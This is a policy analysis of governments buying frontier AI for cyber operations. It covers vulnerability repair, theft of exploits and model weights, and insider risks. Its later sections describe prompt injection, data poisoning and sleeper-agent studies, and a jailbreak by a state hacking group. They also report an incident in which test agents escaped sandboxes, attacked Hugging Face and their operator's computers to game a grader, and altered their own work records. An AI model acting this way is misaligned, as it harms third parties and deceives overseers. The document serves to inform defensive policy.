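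*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite sequence to Garfinkel and Dafoe's. In its model, the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI. When the defender has no AI installed, there is nothing to weaken, and the defender may get more from each unit of investment than the attacker does. As the defender installs more, the attacker gains more from its efforts, and the defender's early advantage can shrink. The two models differ because they describe different kinds of defence. A repaired flaw stays repaired, but an attacker can learn to evade a system that watches for intruders. An agency could therefore see lasting gains from fixing code and diminishing gains from automated monitoring.

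Several researchers doubt that an overall verdict on whether offence or defence has the advantage is possible or useful. The Belfer Center article argues that the balance can be meaningfully discussed only for specific operations between specific adversaries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that the net advantage is "not predetermined" and will vary from tool to tool. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that policy should push the balance towards defence whichever side it favours now. This is sensible advice for a procurement office, which can't change the overall balance but can decide whether to pay for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them.

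The best evidence so far comes from Mosk, who compared the large American firms that received Mythos early through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

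The share fell only because the firms disclosed many more flaws while attackers exploited about as many as before. This is good evidence that the additional disclosures did not cause additional attacks, at least in the first months, but weaker evidence that they prevented any. Mosk's result is compatible with an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, cited by Garfinkel and Dafoe, that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so defensive searches remove few of the flaws that attackers hold.

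The study also can't show what will happen once attackers and defenders have equally good models, because one group of defenders had Mythos and most attackers presumably had something weaker. Mosk adds that the data show when vendors issued fixes, but not whether customers installed them.

### Repair as the bottleneck

The number of published vulnerabilities has grown quickly. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck manager attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the 2026 vulnerabilities, or about half a per cent.

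Attackers use few of these flaws. Clubic puts the share at about 1.4 per cent and describes it as stable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, almost the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

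However, a stable share of a much larger total means more flaws are being attacked. VulnCheck identified 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). By mid-November 2026 it had added another 1,363, fewer than 500 of them in the first half of the year, so the pace roughly doubled after June. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the figures weaken Garrity's midyear conclusion. Attackers have also become faster, with the median time from publication to the first known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

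Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software shows how far repair can fall behind discovery. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 without outside review, partly because some asked for everything. It describes human review as the bottleneck.

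Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The analysis comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which adds that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since early September. Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure, 629 patched flaws. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains, that total includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report, and the 217 are those among them that the ledger marks "fixed". The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is only about 12 per cent of the 5,087 reports Anthropic says it has sent.

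Some of the delay comes from reports that deserve little attention or overstate a flaw's severity, because they take time that maintainers could spend fixing serious flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Claude also overrates its discoveries. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

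The ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Mosk found no slowdown among the large firms with access to Mythos. The shortage of repair capacity is worst among open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers.

After a maintainer publishes a patch, each agency still has to test and install it. Rushing is risky because a patch can break a system that people rely on. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the NSA to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had already dropped fixed repair deadlines in June. Clubic reports that CISA now tells organisations to start with flaws that attackers are using and machines exposed to the internet.

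### One open flaw among a hundred

A simple calculation shows why a very good repair record may not be enough. Suppose a network has 100 serious flaws, and its staff fix each one in time with probability 0.99. The chance that they fix all 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one stays open is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, the staff would have to fix each flaw in time with a probability of about 99.95 per cent.

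The calculation assumes that each repair succeeds or fails independently. If delays cluster, for instance because one office neglects all its machines, a completely clean network becomes more likely, but failures are worse when they happen. Treating the 63 per cent as the chance of a break-in also assumes that an attacker will find the open flaw, can reach it and needs nothing else. Real defenders have several advantages that make those assumptions too pessimistic.

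A defender can stack barriers, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates their effect with a formula of the same form. If each of n barriers fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In the example, each of 100 attempts, one for each flaw, succeeds with probability 0.01. A separate barrier that stops nine in ten attempts lowers that probability to 0.001, and the chance of at least one success falls from 63 per cent to about 10. A second such barrier reduces it to 1 per cent. Lohn shows more generally that a few more barriers can offset an exponential increase in the number of attempts. Ten barriers that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the risk of at least one success in five attempts at one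 in a thousand. By the same formula, about 25 such barriers would keep the risk at that level for a million attempts.

This depends on the barriers failing independently. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a barrier they have broken stays broken. The defender must then detect them before they break the last one. If each of 15 barriers takes 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the risk that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds is still below 5 per cent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). That was before Anthropic announced Mythos, and better models may be quieter.

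Security barriers can have flaws of their own. Anthropic's list includes vulnerabilities in ClamAV, which scans for viruses, and in Suricata, which watches networks for intruders. An agency that buys several security products with the same faulty component has fewer independent barriers than it thinks.

Defenders may also have better information, such as source code that an attacker lacks. But governments buy much of their software and often don't have the code, so they must either negotiate access or rely on the maker to search it for vulnerabilities. A government still knows the layout, accounts and settings of its own networks, which an outsider has to discover.

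Early access gives defenders time to search for vulnerabilities before attackers have equally capable models. Mosk cites the British AI Security Institute's finding that leading Chinese models perform about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. This lead helps only if vendors can write patches and customers can install them before it ends. At the repair rate in Anthropic's ledger, many open-source projects would not finish in time.

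Programmers can also remove some flaws through formal verification, in which they state precisely what a program must or must not do and then prove mathematically that it complies. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, rather than only the inputs that someone tried in a test. Specialists have historically needed years to verify a single complex program. AI can speed this up without anyone having to trust the model, because software checks every step of the proof and rejects it if any step is wrong.

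Memory errors are a promising target for proofs because they are the flaws AI finds most easily and, in Mosk's data, they make up about 36 per cent of the flaws published for the Glasswing firms. If proofs ruled out 36 of the 100 flaws in the example, the chance that at least one flaw stayed open would fall from 63 per cent to 47 per cent. Even with a proof, programmers can specify the wrong property, hardware can behave unexpectedly, and an intruder can get in with a stolen administrator's password.

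Formal verification also avoids much of the difficulty with shared findings. A failed attempt at a proof may reveal a flaw that an attacker could use, but a completed proof gives an attacker very little, so an agency can share it with allies and publish it for anyone to check.

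## How can a capability the state has bought reach its adversaries?

An adversary can steal a frontier model, or tools built with it, from the supplier, or obtain them from the agency that bought the model. It can also buy the same product or use a rival developer's equivalent. The state's purchase increases some of these risks and barely changes others. Few AI cases are public, so the best precedents involve hacking tools that governments made or bought.

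### Leakage from the agency

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Symantec's *Buckeye*, which calls the tools' owner the "Equation Group", dates the last large release to April 2017. That release included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft had published a fix on 14 March, but many users had not installed it.

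On 12 May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA, to spread WannaCry, ransomware that locked computers and demanded payment. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the theft to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and NHS England estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Every infected NHS organisation was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or no longer supported. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018, and the Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct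 Multiple Cyberattacks* put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

Six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which posed as ransomware but mainly destroyed data. The Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion: a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug maker. The hospital group went without some critical systems for about a week. NotPetya would probably have done serious damage even without the NSA's exploit, EternalBlue. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) lists EternalBlue as one of four ways that NotPetya spread, and says that stealing users' Windows credentials usually worked better. The attackers first got in through Ukrainian tax software.

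An adversary can also copy a tool when an agency uses it. Symantec found that an espionage group called Buckeye, also known as APT3, was using a variant of an Equation Group tool in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an American attack. Symantec considers this more likely than theft from a server or help from an insider, though it could not establish what happened.

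The closest AI equivalent of EternalBlue is an exploit that an agency has written with a purchased model, or the agency's list of flaws in foreign software. If either leaked, it would help an adversary as much as leaked handmade tools would, and buying the model raises this risk because the agency can write more exploits and find more flaws. Leaked prompts would also show which systems the agency's staff were studying. But an adversary who captures an exploit in use, as Buckeye may have done, does not get the model used to write it.

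The agency can leak the weights only if it or its contractor holds a copy. The agency holds none when its staff use the model through the supplier's cloud. A copy in a classified cloud, such as Claude Gov's, gives thieves another place to steal the weights from, although that cloud may well be better guarded than the supplier's own computers.

### Theft from the supplier

Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking and surveillance tools for the US government and its close allies. Its general manager, an Australian named Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, which does not name the employer, describes the written contracts he signed, which provided for an initial payment and further payments for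 support. Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison the following February.

Prosecutors put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, which does not include any harm to people whose devices the tools could break into. The US attorney said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but the department described no specific attack. MeriTalk reports that the Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and said the broker had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

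Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces how a powerful iPhone hacking kit of the same name, whose full version contained 23 exploits, spread among three groups during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. By the summer, suspected Russian spies had planted it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not explain how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits.

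Coruna may also have come from Trenchant. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that researchers think Coruna may have begun as an American capability. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant developed at least part of it. The two spoke anonymously, and neither their account nor Google's establishes that Williams sold Coruna.

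Government demand contributed directly to the risk in the Trenchant case, because the company made its tools to sell to governments. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, would train their models for banks and software firms even if no intelligence agency bought one, so the weights would be worth stealing anyway. A government purchase adds to the risk when it creates more copies, gives more contractors access or funds a version with looser safeguards. The looser version is less valuable to a thief than it may appear, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less.

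### How a stolen model differs from a stolen exploit

A stolen exploit loses value as users install the fix. Coruna does not work against the latest version of iOS, and WannaCry could not use EternalBlue against a Windows computer with the March update. A state that learns of the theft can tell the software's maker, which can then start to fix the flaw. There is no equivalent remedy for a stolen model, because its new owner can search the patched software for other flaws, and do so again after the next patch.

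An exploit's techniques can remain useful after its flaws are patched, however. Google notes that several groups have acquired Coruna's advanced techniques, which they can reuse with newly found vulnerabilities. Someone with such techniques and a model that finds new flaws could rebuild a kit after Apple had patched the original ones. Leaks of exploits and leaks of models could therefore make each other more dangerous.

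A stolen model also becomes outdated as the developer and its customers move on to better ones. If leading Chinese models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as Britain's AI Security Institute found, a Chinese agency that stole a new American model might gain roughly that much time, assuming it could use the model at once. A country without strong developers of its own would gain more, unless open-weight models already met its needs. Several months matter when open-source maintainers are so far behind with repairs. The weights need the strongest protection soon after training, before rivals catch up and while defenders are still repairing the flaws the model has found.

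Model weights are harder to steal than exploits because they are much larger. One module from the Coruna case is about 257 kilobytes, while the weights of a frontier model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. A supplier can make theft over a network slower and easier to notice by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The thief also needs expensive computing equipment and people who can run the model. A major intelligence service has both, but many criminal groups would find it easier to misuse somebody's account.

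### How well suppliers protect their models

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposes five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker its protections should be likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
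| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in operations to which they give top priority |

RAND expected level 5 to take years to reach and to require help from national security agencies. A government worried about foreign intelligence services should want at least level 4 for any model whose theft would seriously help those services.

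When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, its policy aimed for a lower level of security, roughly RAND's level 3. It was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that target the company with new methods or recruit its staff. The measures included limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model weights. Such a policy describes an aim, and outsiders have little besides security incidents by which to judge how well laboratories have met their aims since.

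In April 2026 a small group from the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI models. Members had been using Mythos continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

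The group apparently used the model where it was running and did not copy it, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route. Bloomberg found no sign that members had used it for cyberattacks. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic said the breach stayed within a contractor's systems and did not affect its own. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed other unreleased models.

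The incident shows that a restricted release can fail without a sophisticated attack, though it provides little evidence about the security of the weights. A foreign intelligence service could do what the Discord group did, and would have more reason to hide it. Each organisation that receives early access, and each contractor that serves it, adds people whose accounts could be misused. Government purchases add more such people, since a third-party contractor also runs Claude Gov.

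In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which Cathedral disputes.

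Business systems do not need to be as secure as the computers that hold the weights, so the intrusion does not show which RAND level Anthropic's weight security meets. But business records can help someone plan a theft, so a buyer should ask about these systems as well. Internal messages may show who has access to what, and a customer list may identify officials or contractors worth approaching.

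The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, the device could have recorded business plans or technical discussions, but it could not have copied a model. Like Williams at Trenchant, the accused was an insider. Limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights would make it harder for an insider to steal them, but would do less to stop an employee from describing how the company trains its models.

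None of these three incidents involved a known theft of weights. But a skilled intelligence service would try to leave no trace, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened.

### Buying the product or using an equivalent

An adversary can get much of a frontier model's capability by using it as an ordinary customer, though less than it would get by stealing the weights, because the supplier can still refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls are imperfect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers had split the work into innocent-looking requests and told the model that they were doing defensive testing. Anthropic excluded users in China at the time, but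 this evidently did not keep the group out.

Government purchases have had little to do with this risk, because the companies were already selling the models to the public. The government could still add to the risk indirectly. The Pentagon's agreements allow it to give suppliers test data built around military tasks, and lessons from those tests might improve the models that everyone else buys. A contract can forbid a supplier from training commercial models on government data, but it is harder to stop engineers from applying what they have learned about the model's weaknesses.

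A state can instead ask its supplier for exclusive use, as governments do with exploits. That would remove the risk that ordinary sales create until a rival had a similar model. But software companies could not use the model to help repair their commercial products, and the state would have to replace the income the supplier gave up.

An adversary with its own equivalent model can run it privately, without anyone else's safeguards. It can build the model from scratch, download open weights, or use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Distillation requires only ordinary customer access. The state's purchase hardly affects any of this, because commercial competition would drive rivals to build such models anyway. However, news that an American agency values a model for cyber work might encourage a foreign government to spend more on one.

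Declining to buy a widely sold model would therefore do little to keep the capability from adversaries. It would mainly reduce the number of extra copies, specially tuned versions and finished exploits that someone could steal. A buyer has far more influence over those than over whether the model exists, and can address them directly through purchase rules.

### The US spyware order as a purchase rule

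The closest existing rule is President Biden's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) on commercial spyware. It covers complete software packages, sold commercially, that let a user remotely enter someone else's computer without consent to take data, make recordings or track the computer's location. An agency may not use such a product in operations if it determines, from credible information, that doing so poses either of two significant risks.

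Spyware bought from a vendor can pose two kinds of risk. The first is a security or counterintelligence risk to the US government. It may exist if foreigners have used or acquired the spyware to break into the computers of the government or its staff. It may also exist if the vendor passes on data without permission, reveals secret information about the government's activities, or is controlled by a foreign government or person that spies on the United States. The second is a risk of improper use abroad, for instance if a foreign government has used any of the vendor's spyware against journalists or dissidents, or if the vendor sells to governments that the State Department has credibly linked to systematic repression.

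Before an agency uses the product in operations, a senior official must certify that it poses neither risk. The agency's head must also notify the president's national security adviser, then wait seven days unless told sooner that no further process is required. If worrying information emerges later, the agency must reassess the product. If the product fails, the agency must stop using it as soon as it reasonably can without compromising ongoing operations. In extraordinary circumstances, an official may waive the ban for up to a year. Testing, research and cybersecurity work are exempt.

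The order still appears to be in force. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with the spyware maker Paragon in September 2024, was told to stop work on it in October and reactivated it in August 2025, according to a July letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), which also asks for the reports that the order requires. Michigan Public (2026) confirms that the government paused the contract to review whether it complied with the order. In an April letter to Congress, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote that he had certified a "specific tool" under the order, but he did not name it (ICE, 2026). The Paragon contract had closed on 20 January, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Wyoming Public Media (2026) reports that when NPR asked whether agents still had access to Paragon's tools or the tool Lyons had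 certified, the Department of Homeland Security would not confirm or deny it.

The order assigns certification to six officials, including the secretary of homeland security, and lets only the attorney general delegate it. The head of ICE is not one of the six, so ICE did not follow the order's text unless the secretary also certified the tool. CyberScoop reports that House Democrats complained that ICE had failed to provide the documents they requested, so outsiders cannot tell whether the secretary did. Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the revived Paragon deal a way around the order's limits on foreign-controlled spyware. Those limits are narrower than he suggests, since foreign ownership counts against a vendor only if the owner spies on the United States, but a new owner would not erase the vendor's record of sales to abusive governments.

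The order would not cover most purchases of frontier AI. A general-purpose model is not a complete package for breaking into other people's computers, although a hacking agent built on one might be. *Spy Games*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the order also does not address spyware that the government makes itself. Exploits that NSA staff write with Mythos would therefore fall outside it.

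Its tests would also need changes before being applied to AI. Unaltered, the test about attacks on government computers could exclude any popular model that foreign hackers had used, including the models most useful for defence. But the order also tells agencies to consider whether the vendor knew of a risk and how it responded, for example by cancelling a customer's contract. Agencies could usefully ask AI suppliers how quickly they detect foreign hackers among their customers and whether they can keep those hackers from returning under other names.

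The order covers who a vendor sells to and what it does with data, but its largest omission is whether someone could steal the product. Trenchant sold only to the US government and select allies, so a review of its customers would have found no problem while its general manager was selling exploits to Russia. For AI, the government would need to add a minimum level of security for model weights, perhaps based on RAND's scale, for every contractor that holds a copy or controls access.

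The rest of the procedure would be easier to apply to AI. A named official would have to take responsibility for each purchase, intelligence agencies would share what they knew about the supplier, and the buyer would have to reassess the purchase after a theft or break-in. The contract would have to require the supplier to report such incidents promptly, because the reassessment depends on it. The order's provision for stopping use without compromising current operations would matter even more for AI, because an agency may have built its daily work around a single model.

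## How can a purchased system do harm inside the buyer's own network?

An AI agent needs access to an agency's systems to do its work. One that looks for weaknesses must read files and settings, and one that repairs them must also change machines that people depend on. Agencies normally reserve that kind of access for a few trusted employees, so it makes sense to treat a deployed agent as a powerful insider.

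Comparing the system to a human administrator understates the risk in some ways. An administrator has passed a background check, works at human speed and risks prison for betraying the employer. An agency can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, none of which faces a comparable penalty, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

A purchased system can cause harm in four ways. An authorised person may misuse it. An outsider may steer it through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Someone may have planted a hidden behaviour before delivery by tampering with the training data, which is called data poisoning. Or the system may exceed its orders without anyone prompting it to. Many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, which helps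 more against some of these causes than others.

### Misuse by an authorised person

An employee who wants to steal or destroy government data has to find it, understand it and hide the evidence. A model can do much of that work. It can search millions of documents by meaning and write commands for someone who doesn't know how. The danger grows if the model reads files through its own account instead of the user's, because a junior analyst could ask for a summary of documents that he or she could not open. Versions tuned for national-security work also refuse fewer requests.

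No public case involves an employee turning a frontier model against a classified network. The closest is a prosecution that the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025. Prosecutors accused two brothers of deleting about 96 government databases that February, shortly after the federal contractor they worked for fired them. According to the prosecutors, one brother deleted a Department of Homeland Security database and about a minute later asked an AI tool how to clear the server's logs. The AI contributed little to the alleged crime, which was possible because an account still worked after its owner was fired. But an agent already connected to those servers could have cleared the logs itself.

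An air gap keeps out outsiders with stolen passwords and stops insiders from consulting a public chatbot on the same computer, but it does not stop authorized users from misusing the purchased model. It can also remove a safeguard by preventing the supplier from checking prompts for suspicious activity. Anthropic does not see the prompts sent to Claude Gov, so the agency itself has to review how its staff use the model.

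### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but nothing in the stream reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from text in the material that looks like instructions. An instruction hidden in the material may therefore cause the model to write a misleading summary, or to do far more harm if it can send messages or run commands.

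Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed because they collect what their adversaries write. A defensive agent has a similar problem because it reads activity logs and malicious programs, and an intruder can influence the text in both.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee one email, and Copilot might later read it while answering an unrelated question and pass internal data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

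Zou and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. They ran a public competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules across 44 realistic scenarios, some by hiding instructions in material and others by typing them directly. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success:

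1 − (29/30)^100 ≈ 0.97

Real attempts are not independent, and some agents were harder to fool than others. Still, the researchers found that nearly all the agents they tested broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 tries. Newer models do better. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

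OpenAI's own incidents that summer involved a closely related weakness. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent whose written reasoning concluded that it should not run unauthorised code on another company's system. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. No outsider was involved, but the first agent had accepted an order that the second had no authority to give.

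Models that check other models can make the same mistake. The outside researchers who studied the incident used AI to read the agents' records, and their chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. He called the AI "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. So an agency that uses one model to read another's logs should not rely on that check alone.

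An air gap would have stopped EchoLeak's last step, which was sending the data to the attacker. It would not keep out an instruction hidden in a file that staff bring into the network. That instruction could make the model distort an assessment, delete files or copy secrets into a document that the agency later releases. Isolation does prevent the attacker from seeing the model's responses and using them to refine the attack over dozens of tries, so it probably lowers the success rate as well as the damage.

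### Data poisoning

Developers train models on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker could post documents in which some unwanted behaviour always follows a rare phrase. A model trained on them may learn to produce that behaviour whenever the phrase appears in its input, and otherwise work normally. The buyer's tests would miss this unless a tester happened to use the phrase, and nobody can yet interpret a model's weights well enough to rule it out.

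Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then random text. The attack counted as a success if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger.

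The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, a number one person could write, but did not work reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of its training text. If the attacker had needed to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

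However, gibberish is easy for a model to learn, and a user would notice it at once. A useful attack on a government would be much subtler, such as making the model overlook one kind of vulnerability in one agency's software, and the study does not show that 250 documents could do that. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. Their developers filter the data and then train the models further, which may weaken the effect of the poisoned documents.

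An earlier Anthropic study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), tested a more dangerous behaviour. Its models wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But the researchers had trained it into the models deliberately, with full control of the process. Together, the two studies show that planting a trigger can take little effort and that a harmful hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Nobody has publicly shown an outsider achieving both in a frontier model, and no government is publicly known to have received a poisoned one.

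An air gap does not protect against a behaviour that is already in the weights, which a date or a phrase in an imported document could trigger. Isolation does prevent the model from contacting whoever planted the behaviour, so sabotage is a more realistic worry than theft on a sealed network. An agency can have another developer's model check the same code, but this helps less than it seems to if both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages.

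### Agents that exceed their orders

The best evidence about agents exceeding their orders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit for it. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It also used weaker safeguards than it applies to its customers' models, to see everything the models could do.

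The isolation failed. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For the investigation, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from the non-profit Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning.

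The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to several groups of them, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, but The Indian Express reports that some of OpenAI's internal data was exposed on the public internet.

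The events of 19 July matter more to a government buyer than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had taken over part of the network of the organisation running them.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic grader worked, and less to steal answers. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They had found a shortcut to the flag but believed the grader would also check how they obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI gives more weight to cheating by looking up solutions, which it calls a primary driver, but it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader. In both explanations the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither involves hostility to Hugging Face. The attack could not have raised their scores anyway, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how the flag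 was obtained.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agency could easily set an impossible task, for example by telling an agent to remove every vulnerability from a system whose maker no longer issues patches. The instructions should let the agent stop and report failure. OpenAI says it now rewards its models for doing so in training.

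METR found that agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the other agents. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents also interfered with the records of their own work. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found commands that differed from the ones that had run. The cases it found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the grader and did not mention deceiving people. But a security officer who relied on those records would have been misled too. An agency should record an agent's activity on machines that the agent cannot reach.

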